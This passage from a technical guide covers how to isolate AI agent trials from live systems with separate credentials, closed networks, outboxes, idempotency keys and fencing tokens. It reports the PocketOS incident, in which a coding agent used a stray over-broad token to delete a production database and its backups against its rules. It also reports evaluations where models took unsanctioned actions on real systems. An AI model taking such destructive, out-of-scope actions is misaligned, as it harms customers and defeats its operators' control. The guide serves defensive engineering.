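An agent that can run its own commands may find another way to the live system, even if every name leads to the copy. This happened at PocketOS on Friday 24 April 2026 (the date is from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had a routine task in the staging environment. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

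The agent found credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at the cloud provider Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its service. But the token allowed every operation in Railway's management interface, including deleting volumes.

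The agent sent one request to delete a volume by its identifier. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation or check which environment the volume belonged to. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on it, so the request deleted both. The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at car rental counters where staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, but its newest customers were missing from that database, while the payment company continued to bill them.

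Accounts of the recovery differ. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the company recovered everything. He adds that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane relays the news from Railway's chief executive. Financial Express also reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

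The later accounts are probably right about the outcome, since Crane had strong reason to contradict Railway but welcomed the news. Techzine's version fits the situation before 27 April. However, only Railway says outright that every record came back, and none of these accounts cites an independent check. People planning a trial can still learn from that weekend, when PocketOS had to run its business without three months of data while it waited to find out whether a copy existed.

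### Why an instruction is not a boundary

PocketOS had told its agent not to do this. According to Crane, the project's rules and Cursor's built-in instructions both covered destructive actions. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of what led to the deletion request. But it shows that the rule was available to the model and didn't prevent the deletion.

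An instruction in a prompt makes some of the model's actions less likely, but it has no effect once the model has produced a request, because the server never receives the prompt. Railway's server checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the enforcement in the interfaces and tokens. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval failed differently, because it was lost when the conversation was shortened.

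Instructions are still useful because they can reduce the number of attempts the other barriers have to stop and specify what the agent should do when a barrier blocks it. For example, the shop might write that all refunds in the trial wait for approval and that the agent should report any missing data. But the trial isn't ready to start if its safety depends on the agent obeying these instructions.

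The same applies to software that asks for consent or tries to recognise agents. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human explicitly agrees. Madden considers this insufficient, and concedes that no tool can stop a program that has a database's credentials from opening its own connection. Prisma is promoting a new version as the remedy, so the company has an interest in calling the older commands inadequate, but the concession applies to the new version too.

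### Separate accounts and credentials that work only on the copy

The strongest way to separate credentials is to run the trial in a separate cloud account, or at least a separate project. Credentials issued in the trial account then give no access to the live account unless someone grants it. If PocketOS had kept staging and production in separate accounts, and stored only staging tokens on the agent's machine, the same mistaken request would have destroyed at most a staging volume.

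A branch is quick to make and takes little extra storage, but it usually has to stay in the original's storage system, often under the same administration, so the shop may not be able to put it in a separate account. The shop can either restore a backup in a separate account or make a branch next to the live database and rely on narrower credentials. For a first trial with an agent that can run arbitrary commands, the restored backup is worth the extra time and storage. For an agent that has only two narrow tools, a branch may be enough.

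How narrow credentials can be depends on the provider, and the two sides of the PocketOS case disagree about what limits Railway's tokens allow. Crane writes that the tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and says a user can restrict a project token to a single environment. The token that the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's screens made it easy to create a token with too much access, and Crane evidently didn't know that he had created one. The shop should therefore test what each token can do and not rely on the label that says what it is for.

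A branch may also come with the original's access rules. According to SingleStore's *Database Branching*, the documentation for a commercial database, a branch inherits user permissions from its parent. A clerk's account that can edit live orders can therefore edit the branch as well. If the shop gives the agent that account, tests on the branch will succeed without revealing that the account still works on the live orders. A separate trial account has the same problem if the shop gives it rights on the live database before branching so that the branch will inherit them.

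It is safer to make the branch first, then create a new account with rights on the branch alone. The shop also has to remove inherited rights that the trial doesn't need. Otherwise the warehouse program's account, for example, could change the copy by mistake and confuse Thursday's review. The agent's account should have no right to create or delete databases. SingleStore normally makes a branch on the same cluster, the group of machines that runs the original. Its documentation includes an example in which an administrator drops the original database and gives its name to the branch, and an agent with the same rights could do this too.

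Other products have different rules. On Lakebase, the copied accounts are independent of the originals, but the same password opens both databases until the shop sets a new one on the copy. Anyone using another service needs to look up its rule and test it with a real login.

### Credentials on the agent's machine

Removing secrets from the copied database, as described in the previous section, doesn't remove those on the computer where the agent runs. Developers' machines tend to accumulate secrets in settings files, command history, old versions of code and the folders where command-line tools store logins. An agent running under the developer's own user account has access to all of these. The shop should start it on a fresh machine or in a fresh container, a closed-off environment with its own files, and add only what the trial needs.

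The agent doesn't even need to see the password for the copy, because the runtime can hold it and open the connection whenever the agent calls a tool. The agent then can't put the password in its notes, a log or the text it sends to the model's provider. If the agent must be able to read a credential, that credential should work only on the copy and expire when the trial ends.

Railway offers a version of this arrangement. As Abdelwahab describes it, Railway's server for agents lets the user log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may manage, without leaving a token on disk. He argues that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but a fixed set protects live data only if none of its tools can damage that data. Crane objected to the same server at the time of the deletion because he thought it was built on the same permissions that had failed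 him.

### A closed network, including the management interfaces

The PocketOS agent sent its request to Railway's management interface, where customers create, change and delete the machines and disks that databases run on. It did not need to log in to the production database, so a database account limited to the copy would have made no difference. Most cloud services have such an interface, usually reachable from anywhere on the internet.

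Outbound connections should therefore be closed by default, with a short list of exceptions. The shop's agent needs to reach the copy of the order database and the outbox. It doesn't need to reach the language model's host if the runtime contacts the model for it. Everything else stays closed, including the live database, the cloud provider's management interface, the internal administration pages and the wider internet. Many cloud machines can also request temporary credentials from a special local address, which should be blocked too. The block has to be in the network or the operating system, outside the environment the agent controls, because an agent with administrator rights on its own machine could remove a local rule.

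A safeguard on one access route may be missing from another. Abdelwahab writes that, at the time of the PocketOS deletion, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the management interface for programs deleted it immediately. A shop that had tested deletion only in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that its agent's deletions could be undone too.

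Network rules distinguish between addresses, so they can't separate the copy from the live system when the two share one. Railway's management interface serves staging and production from the same address, and a copy in a separate schema is on the same server as the original. In those cases, only the credentials keep the agent out of the live data.

Specialist AI testers have also had problems with network access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models had wrongly been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs for which testers had deliberately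 left internet access on. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

These tests measured hacking ability with the models' usual misuse filters switched off, so they don't indicate how often a support agent would do anything similar. The remedies are still relevant. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before a test begins would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI will now require a reason for granting internet access, which it used to grant by default in this kind of test.

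### A check before the trial starts

Before Monday at 09:00, someone at the shop should list every credential and route the agent can use and prove that the live system rejects each one.

1. **Search as the agent.** Log in to the trial environment under the agent's user account and look for passwords, keys and tokens in files, environment settings, saved logins and the copy itself. Add the credentials that the runtime uses on the agent's behalf.
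2. **Try each credential on the live system.** Do this from a machine that can reach the live system, because a closed network would make even a valid password appear useless. For a database, try to log in and read one row. For a management token, create an empty volume in the live account and try to delete it.
3. **Try each route from inside the trial.** Attempt to connect to the live database, the live buckets and queues, the management interface and an ordinary website. Every attempt should fail.
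4. **Confirm that the tests work.** Repeat them with a clerk's or administrator's valid credentials from a permitted machine. If these also fail, the earlier refusals may have come from a mistyped address.
5. **Ask for something that isn't in the copy.** Request the loyalty points through the agent's own tools, and check that the result is an error and that the live database's log shows no connection.
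6. **Check the backups.** Make sure that a recent backup of the live data exists where none of the listed credentials can delete it, and restore it once.

If any credential or route gives the agent access outside the copy, the shop blocks it and runs the whole list again. It also repeats the list whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, since each tool may bring its own credentials and route out of the copy.

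## Holding back emails, payments and other outside actions

With the network closed, the agent can send things to the outside world only through the outbox. In live work, each message would reach someone the shop doesn't control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and data between tasks, notes that such effects often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own what it has changed. The shop therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the agent asks to send an email, make a payment or make a call to another company.

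### Four ways to handle an outside action

The shop can block the action, simulate a reply, hold the request in an outbox, or send it to a test service run by the provider. Each choice changes how realistic the trial is and what the shop can still use on Thursday:

| Option | What the agent gets back | What the trial can test | What the shop can release later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | an error | the steps up to the action | nothing |
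| Simulate | an invented result | the steps after it too | nothing, unless the request is also stored |
| Outbox | a notice that the action is waiting | the exact request | the request itself |
| Test service | a reply from the provider's software | the request's format and the handling of errors | nothing, because live use needs a new request |

Blocking is the safest option and the least realistic. It suits actions that the task doesn't need, such as writing to a supplier. But if a refund is blocked, the agent can't continue handling the complaint, so the shop never finds out what it would have done next.

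*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes coding agents faster. While a slow tool is running, the system predicts the agent's next tool calls and runs them early in private copy-on-write copies. If a prediction is wrong, it discards the copy. It can't discard a message that has left the machine, so it blocks network sends and other actions that it can't defer. A blocked call waits until the agent itself reaches that step, and then runs for real. In a test with 20 hidden hazards, including two network sends that were unsafe to repeat, the system caught all 20. Blocking only reduces TomasuLLM's speed gain, because the real call follows soon afterwards, whereas in a trial no real call may run before promotion.

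A simulated reply lets the agent carry on, but the trial is only as realistic as the replies. If every simulated refund succeeds, the shop doesn't learn how the agent treats a customer whose refund fails. It's better to base the replies on records of real ones, including refusals and delays. Having a language model invent them is riskier. TomasuLLM uses a model built to predict tool results, which matched the real results of coding tools 65% of the time. Payment replies are more regular, so a fixed template would probably do better than a model.

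An outbox keeps the exact request so that a reviewer can read it and the shop can send it later. Mohammadi and colleagues use one for emails in Atomix, their transaction system for agents. Atomix gives the agent an artificial reply saying that the email is queued, and sends the email only if the transaction commits. This is realistic because mail programs queue messages anyway and an agent rarely needs anything back from them. But Atomix holds back only actions that someone has labelled irreversible. It makes real hotel and flight bookings and cancels them if the transaction fails, so each of those bookings would be a leak in a trial.

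Atomix depends on correct labels to hold messages back. Mohammadi and colleagues made 500 attempts to send messages that should never have gone out, using a real mail and web receiver. None got through with the right label, but 300 did with a wrong one. All 500 legitimate messages in a parallel test arrived, so Atomix wasn't stopping everything. The shop should therefore hold actions by default, so that those from a new, unlabelled tool go to the outbox.

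Many payment companies also run a test service in which no real money moves. The shop can use it to check whether its refund tool builds a valid request and how the agent reacts to real error codes. But a test service normally has its own records, which don't include the customer's original payment, so the shop would have to create a matching test payment before the agent could refund it. For email, the nearest equivalent is a shop-controlled mailbox that catches every message.

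The shop can combine these options. Before Monday, it can try out the refund tool on the test service. During the trial, it can hold each refund request in the outbox and give the agent a simulated reply.

### When the next step needs the payment reference

Suppose a customer reports that the jug in order 1072 arrived broken, and the agent requests a refund of £30. In live work, the payment company would reply with a status, an amount and a reference. The agent would then write the reference into the refund row, email it to the customer and close the complaint.

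If the tool replies only that the refund is waiting, the agent can't complete the row. It might stop there, leave the field blank, or request the refund again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for how companies should build tools for agents, lists ambiguous results among the reasons agents repeat a call.

A made-up reference such as TRIAL-0007 avoids this. Each refund needs a different one, and it must never match a real reference issued by the payment company. If the database accepts only the company's format, the runtime can invent references in that format and keep a list of them, but a reviewer will no longer recognise them at a glance.

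The runtime also has to mark everything the agent derives from the reference. A text search for TRIAL-0007 would find the refund row and the email. It would miss the closed complaint, which doesn't contain the reference but depends on a refund that hasn't happened.

TomasuLLM also lets work continue on invented results, and its rule for handling them could be used here. It predicts what a running tool will return and drafts the agent's next steps from the prediction. The prediction never counts as evidence for accepting anything. When the tool finishes, TomasuLLM compares the prediction with the real result. If they differ, it keeps the real result and discards every step drafted from the prediction. If they match, those steps remain candidates but must still pass their own checks. To match, all fields must be identical except those someone has listed as bound to vary, such as running times.

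The shop can apply the same rule on Thursday, when it releases the refund and the payment company replies. The real reference will always differ from the made-up one, so the shop lists it as a field to replace. The status, amount and currency have to match:

| Item from the trial | Refund succeeds as simulated | Payment company declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund row | insert the real reference | record the failure |
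| Email to the customer | insert the real reference, then send | discard |
| Closed complaint | keep | discard and leave the complaint open |

The reference is harder to repair if the agent has put it in a file name or looked it up in another table. The runtime also can't reliably tell which later steps relied on it, because a language model rereads the whole conversation before each step. A cautious shop would treat everything the agent did on that complaint after the simulated reply as derived from that reply, and have the agent redo whatever a simple replacement can't fix. It would also start a new conversation for each complaint, so that a made-up reference in one couldn't affect those that follow.

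### How Cordon follows a whole task

Cordon, a system from Chen and colleagues, holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task. It sits between the agent and its tools, so it can read the details of each call before the call takes effect. It also keeps a record of derived results as the agent works.

The paper's main example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own. The danger is that a summary of files containing a secret is about to leave the company.

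Cordon handles the task in five steps:

1. **It applies local changes to shadow state.** File writes and deletions go into a private layer, much as they do in BranchFS.
2. **It puts outside actions in an outbox.** Each entry records the destination, the content, where the content came from, whether someone has authorised the action, and whether it has been released.
3. **It records which results influenced which actions.** Every tool result gets an identifier. When the agent summarises a result, passes it to a command or uses it in a message, Cordon links the old identifier to the new item. In the example, the links run from the log to the summary to the Slack message, even if the summary no longer contains the key itself.
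4. **It validates the task as a whole.** The check covers the links, the permissions, the local changes and the waiting actions together.
5. **It commits or aborts.** Committing promotes the local changes and releases the approved actions. Aborting discards the changes and cancels the actions.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

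E stands for the outside actions, W for the local writes and D for the local deletions. Cₜ stands for the constraints at the time of the decision, namely the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy. The arrow means that Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the constraints, every outside action is still waiting, and Cordon can still undo the local changes.

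The small t matters in a three-day trial. If the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds on Wednesday, Thursday's validation has to use the new limit, even though the old one applied when the agent made its requests. The middle condition, staged(E), is false if even one of the 12 payments has already left, and the task that contains that payment then can't commit in the normal way.

### Promoting data and releasing actions are separate steps

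When a task commits, Cordon promotes local changes and releases outside actions separately, because it can undo only the local changes. It first writes a *manifest*, which lists the waiting changes, deletions and outside actions, together with proof that validation succeeded. It promotes the local changes only if they still match the manifest. Cordon keeps the outside actions in the outbox until it marks them as ready, then tracks each one individually.

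The manifest also helps after a crash. What Cordon does on restarting depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the time of the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | aborts the task |
| Running, with only some steps confirmed | asks a person to review it |
| Being validated | validates it again |
| Validated, with promotion unfinished | finishes if the files match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
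| Committed, aborted or rolled back | leaves it alone, except for unfinished outbox entries |

Outbox entries that are waiting or cancelled stay that way. Cordon resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the available information and leaves the case for people to examine or correct. This may delay a customer's refund, but resending without evidence could pay it twice.

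The shop can't use the Cordon prototype on its own for its orders, because they are in a database and the prototype's shadow state covers only files and some settings. The shop would have to combine Cordon's outbox and rules with a database branch. Cordon also copies the agent's working folder each time it runs a command, so commands start more slowly as the folder grows.

### What the tests of Cordon measured

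Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26 entirely. Chen and colleagues built the set by pairing each of nine kinds of defence with each of five kinds of risk, such as secrets leaving in disguised form and commands that delete too many files. Cordon's record of influences and waiting changes is designed to reveal these risks, so the result supports the idea that some dangers are visible only across several steps.

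Cordon's effect on running time depended mostly on the wait for approval. The 45 workflows took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.35 seconds, or 22.7% longer, with Cordon and every request approved. Rejecting risky requests instead brought the average down to 23.64 seconds, because rejected tasks ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. But every workflow contained something risky, and cutting off long, unsafe runs saved a lot of time. That saving would mostly disappear in the shop's trial, where most requests should be harmless. The wait would also be far longer, since a refund requested on Monday may stay in the outbox until Thursday.

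To test rollback, the team scripted five failures and ran 15 trials. Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences behind. The restore command of Git, a widely used version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, but this comparison exaggerates Cordon's advantage because the command ignores files that Git doesn't track. Resetting with Git and then deleting untracked files also left no differences. The agent's work resumed properly in only 12 of the 15 trials with that method, because Git didn't restore changed file permissions, and in all 15 with Cordon. Cordon's whole recovery, including the failed step and the check afterwards, took 179 milliseconds, against 100 to 111 for the Git methods, a difference too small to notice next to a language model's response time.

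The team also tested whether Cordon interferes with ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it, a difference the team attributes to chance. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

Cordon's guarantees cover only the tools it can observe. If a plugin's own code sends an email but the plugin reports only that it "updated the ticket", Cordon can't hold the email. It rejects or logs tools that can't describe their effects, but a tool with a wrong description would get past it. The closed network from the previous section is still necessary because it stops the plugin's email whether or not Cordon detects it.

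### Releasing each payment once

On Thursday the shop approves the £30 refund for order 1072 and releases it. The connection drops before the payment company replies, so the shop can't tell whether the customer has been paid. If it repeats the request, the customer may get £60.

An *idempotency key*, a unique code attached to a request, solves this problem because the receiver carries out only one request for each code. According to the documentation page *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves its first response for each key, even if that response is an error, and returns it whenever the same key arrives again. If a request reuses a key with different details, Stripe refuses it.

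This protection can end after 24 hours, because Stripe may then delete the key and treat a repeated request as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers whose connection failed to retry with the same key and details during the first 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original request. Stripe doesn't receive a key until the shop uses it, so the shop can create one on Tuesday and first use it on Thursday. But if the release fails on Thursday and nobody returns to it until Monday, someone has to look up the refund before trying again.

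The agent shouldn't create the keys that identify repeat requests. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model restored to an earlier checkpoint tends to write a slightly different request with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In the paper's small test with a simulated bank, every restored run paid twice, and none of the runs without a restore did.

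The runtime can derive the key from facts that stay the same. The *Agent-First Tool API* paper computes it from selected input fields and returns the stored result if the same key recurs within a set period. If the shop used only the order number, a customer with two broken items in one order would get only one refund. If it included the amount, a second attempt with a corrected amount would get a new key, and both refunds would go out. The complaint number and the item work better, because a second attempt with a changed amount then has the same key but different details. Stripe rejects such a request, so somebody has to look into it.

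During the trial, the outbox must apply the same rule and reject a second entry with the same key, because the payment company can't recognise a duplicate it hasn't received yet.

Not every outside service supports keys properly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout system whose ordinary web interface requires a key for every change. Its interface for agents has a field for the key but doesn't require it, so an agent can complete a purchase without one. Ordinary email has no such key. If the shop's mail program crashes while sending a message, the shop may have to risk either sending it twice or not sending it at all.

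### Which comes first, the data or the payment

Each approved refund changes the live database and moves money, and the release program may crash between the two. If it crashes after sending the payment, the customer has £30 but the live database has no record of it, and a clerk who reads the complaint may refund her again. If it crashes after writing a refund row that marks the money as paid, the clerk will tell her to wait for a payment that was never sent.

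The shop can avoid both problems by promoting the row first, with an honest status:

1. Promote the refund row as "approved, not yet paid", together with its idempotency key.
2. Release the payment with that key.
3. When the company confirms it, replace TRIAL-0007 with the real reference, mark the refund as paid and close the complaint.
4. Send the email.

A crash at any point before the email then leaves a row showing the staff what to check. The email goes last because, unlike a row, it can't be corrected once the customer has read it. The email also contains the real reference, which doesn't exist until the payment company replies.

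The shop can't release all 12 payments as a single unit. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the outside services would have to support a joint commit, which ordinary web services and mail servers don't. Atomix releases outside actions one at a time. If one keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which went out and which didn't. The shop should treat each complaint as a separate unit, so that a failure in the eighth refund doesn't leave the ninth customer waiting.

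### Why undoing is weaker than not sending

Instead of holding refunds back, the shop could let them go out and charge customers again if the refunds turn out to be wrong. That would be compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed it for transactions that run so long that locking the data would hold everyone else up. A saga is a long transaction divided into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Every step that the system may have to undo has a compensating step, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees that it will either finish the sequence

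T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to give up after step j, undo the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating step undoes what the original step accomplished but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. The system cancels the reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the old number, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime.

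Other people and programs can also act on a step before the system reverses it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as a way to undo a transaction whose results others have already read, without undoing everything they did. That limits the disruption, but work based on the original step stays in place. If the shop's accounts program put Tuesday's refunds into a report, charging the customers on Thursday to reverse them doesn't change the report.

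For the £30 refund, the compensating step would be a new charge to the customer's card. The card may have expired, and the shop may need her permission. Even if the charge succeeds, her bank statement will show two transactions, and she will have a new reason to complain. To make the charge itself, the agent would also need permission to take money from customers, which is more dangerous than permission to refund them. A sent email has no compensating step, so the shop can only send another to apologise.

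Mohammadi and colleagues measured this weakness with 500 messages that should never have gone out, and compensation let 400 of them through. It failed in four of the five situations they tested because it can't unsend a message. They ran each situation equally often, so the 80% rate doesn't predict how often compensation would fail in real systems, but it would fail there for the same reason.

If a refund needs compensating during a trial, it has already leaked, so compensation is for mistakes that the shop discovers after promotion. It works better with preparation, and *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Suppose the shop learns on Friday that the agent calculated some refunds from an outdated price list. The links would let it find and correct the refunds that relied on the list without going through all 12 by hand. Few existing systems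 would help, since only 27 of the 435 works that the survey analysed offer any way to roll back.

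## Making trial writes expire

If nobody looks at the trial on Thursday and its writes don't expire, the 52 rows stay in the copy and the 12 payments stay in the outbox. They can't harm a customer there, but they become riskier to use as they age. Someone who finds them in November, after customers have moved again and clerks have paid some of the refunds, may mistake them for approved work and promote them. With an expiry, the system discards a forgotten trial unless someone decides to keep some of it.

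Neon says it added expiry to its branches partly because developers forgot to delete preview environments and test branches, and agents had begun to create thousands more. Copies of personal data accumulate in the same way. A shop that runs a trial every week and deletes nothing has about 50 copies of its customers' addresses after a year.

After a trial is discarded, the complaints the agent closed in the copy are still open in the live system, but staff may leave them alone because they think the agent is handling them. When a trial expires, the system should therefore notify staff that 52 rows and 12 payments are undecided. Jarmak (2026) similarly warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that recording an agent's timeout as a success destroys the evidence that something failed.

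### Four deadlines

"The trial expires on Thursday at 09:00" can mean four different things. If all four happened at that moment, the database would delete the copy just as the reviewers sat down to read it. The shop could separate them like this:

| What ends | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permission to write | Thursday 09:00 | the copy and the outbox refuse new entries |
| The validity of the trial's data | Thursday 17:00 | the shop may no longer promote the rows |
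| The validity of waiting outside actions | Thursday 17:00, or earlier | the shop may no longer send them |
| The stored data | Friday 17:00 for the copy, later for backups | nobody can read the data |

The gap between the first two deadlines gives the reviewers a working day with data that no longer change.

Outside actions need their own deadlines because some go stale sooner than others. If the agent writes an email on Tuesday promising a call "tomorrow", the email is wrong by Thursday. A refund for a broken jug is still right on Thursday, unless a clerk has already paid it. The shop can set a default time limit for each type of action and let the agent ask for a shorter one, but never a longer one.

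Physical deletion comes last and takes longest. If the shop's nightly backup includes the copy and the shop keeps backups for 30 days, an address the agent read on Monday is still in storage a month after the trial. The shop can leave the copy out of its backups, since losing it would mean losing only the agent's work. The shop's own logs and those of the company that runs the language model are easier to overlook.

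### A write that arrives four minutes late

A *lease* is a permission with an end time. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer with a lease on a file can rely on its local copy because, until the lease ends, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, others have to wait only until the lease ends to change the file.

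A lease tells the others when they may go ahead, but it doesn't stop the former holder. Suppose the shop's runtime enforces the deadline by checking the time before each write:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59 | The runtime sees that the agent may still write and prepares a new address for order 1041. Then its machine freezes. |
| 09:00 | The agent's permission ends. |
| 09:02 | A reviewer approves the address in the copy, 3 Station Road. |
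| 09:04 | The machine resumes, and the runtime sends its write, which changes the address to 5 Station Road. |
| 10:00 | The shop promotes the row, with an address that nobody has reviewed. |

Moving the check closer to the write doesn't help, because a process can pause at any point, including between its last check and the write (Kleppmann, 2016). Some programs stop everything while they clear unused memory, occasionally for minutes. A process may also wait for a slow disk, or someone may suspend it by accident. Even without a pause, the network can delay a request that was sent in time, as it did for about 90 seconds in one incident at GitHub. The database HBase once had this fault.

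Jarmak applies the argument to coding agents. When a lease runs out, the scheduler (the program that hands out work) may give the task to another worker while the first is still running. A check by the scheduler can't prevent a late write from the first worker, because the scheduler no longer has reliable information about which workers are active, so the check has to happen where the write arrives.

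### How the storage refuses it

A fencing token makes that check possible. In Kleppmann's example, one client receives a lease with token 33 and then pauses until the lease expires. A second client gets token 34 and writes to the storage. When the first client resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage rejects the write because it has already processed one with token 34.

In the shop's trial, nobody takes over from the agent at 09:00. If the agent's number is 33 and no write with 34 arrives, the copy will accept the agent's late write. Ending the trial must therefore raise the lowest number that the copy accepts. At 09:00 the shop's control program sets this minimum to 34, even though nobody holds 34. When the runtime sends its write at 09:04 with number 33, the copy rejects it, and the approved address stays as it was.

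The reviewers should start only after the copy has confirmed the new number. If the control program crashes at 08:58, the agent can still write at 09:30, regardless of the schedule.

PostgreSQL doesn't check such numbers by itself, but the shop can add the check. The copy already contains a one-row table that identifies the trial, and the shop can store the lowest accepted number there. The agent's tools then write only through a database function that compares the numbers and changes the order in the same transaction. The function keeps the one-row table locked throughout so that the number can't rise between the comparison and the change. The agent's account may call the function but not edit the tables directly. The outbox has to apply the same check, or a refund request could arrive after the reviewers have gone through the list.

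A cruder method may be enough for a trial with a single agent process. At 09:00 the shop disables the agent's database account and closes its open connections. It has to do both, because disabling a login in PostgreSQL doesn't end sessions that are already open. The method fails if the agent's process freezes on Tuesday and the runtime starts a replacement under the same account, because without a number the database can't tell the two apart when the old process resumes. Ordinary file systems don't check numbers, so the shop should also detach the folder of reply templates from the agent's machine at the deadline.

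Some products issue the numbers. For example, Hazelcast, a platform for sharing data between programs, has a lock that gives each new holder a higher number. The storage still has to compare the numbers, because a lock service can only hand them out. The coordination service etcd comes with two small example programs that reproduce the late write and its refusal. Builders can use them to understand the fault before testing for it.

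A worker with the current number passes the check. Jarmak writes that this earns the worker the right to have its write evaluated, with no presumption that the write is correct.

### Clocks that disagree

Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous clock errors. A fast server clock makes the server treat a lease as finished while the holder is still relying on it, and a slow holder clock makes the holder keep relying on a lease after it has ended. The opposite errors only make the holder stop or renew too early.

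A careful holder therefore counts on less time than the server granted. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

t꜀ = max(0, tₛ − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where tₛ is the term that the server granted, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each side needs to process it, and ε is an allowance for the difference between the clocks. If a permission lasts 600 seconds, the message takes one second in all and the clocks may differ by five, the holder should stop after 594 seconds.

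Over 72 hours a few seconds hardly matter, but a wrong time zone does. If someone enters "09:00" without a time zone and the server reads it as UTC, a British shop's trial ends an hour late in summer. Neon rejects expiry times that don't include a time zone.

With fencing, a wrong clock can change when the trial ends but can't let a write through afterwards. Kleppmann recommends designing systems this way, so that bad timing can slow them down but can't make them incorrect. He criticises Redlock, a locking method for the data store Redis, because it depends on accurate timing and doesn't produce the rising number that fencing needs. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion.

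The shop can also give the agent a series of short leases, for example ten minutes each, with the last ending no later than Thursday at 09:00. If the staff lose contact with the agent's machine on Tuesday, its permission will run out within ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton found that frequent renewal added little load in their file system. With a ten-second term, the load on the server was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never ended. The right term depends on how often the holder uses its permission, so ten seconds may not suit agents.

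### Access that an agent passes on

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. For example, the shop's support agent could start a helper that looks up and corrects addresses. If its permission lasted until Friday, the helper could keep changing orders while the reviewers read them.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule against this. Every permission has a time limit τ, and when one agent passes a permission on to the next,

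τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

so the recipient's limit may be shorter than the giver's but never longer. No permission may be open-ended. An agent that needs access for a long time gets it through repeated renewals, and the system records each one.

A builder who applies the rule has to compare end times, not durations. Suppose the support agent starts its helper on Wednesday at 15:00 with a permission for 24 hours. That is shorter than the agent's 72 hours, but it runs until Thursday at 15:00, six hours after the agent's permission expires. In Tallam's design this mistake would do no damage, because an action needs an unexpired permission at every link of the chain. After 09:00 on Thursday the support agent's permission no longer counts, so the helper can't use its permission either.

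A database that receives only the helper's password cannot link the helper to the chain. The runtime should therefore issue the helper's credentials itself and attach the trial's fencing number to the helper's writes, so that raising the number stops both agents at once. Tallam built and tested the part of the architecture that makes these decisions, and the limits held in every trial, but none of the tests used working agents.

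### What happens to an expired branch

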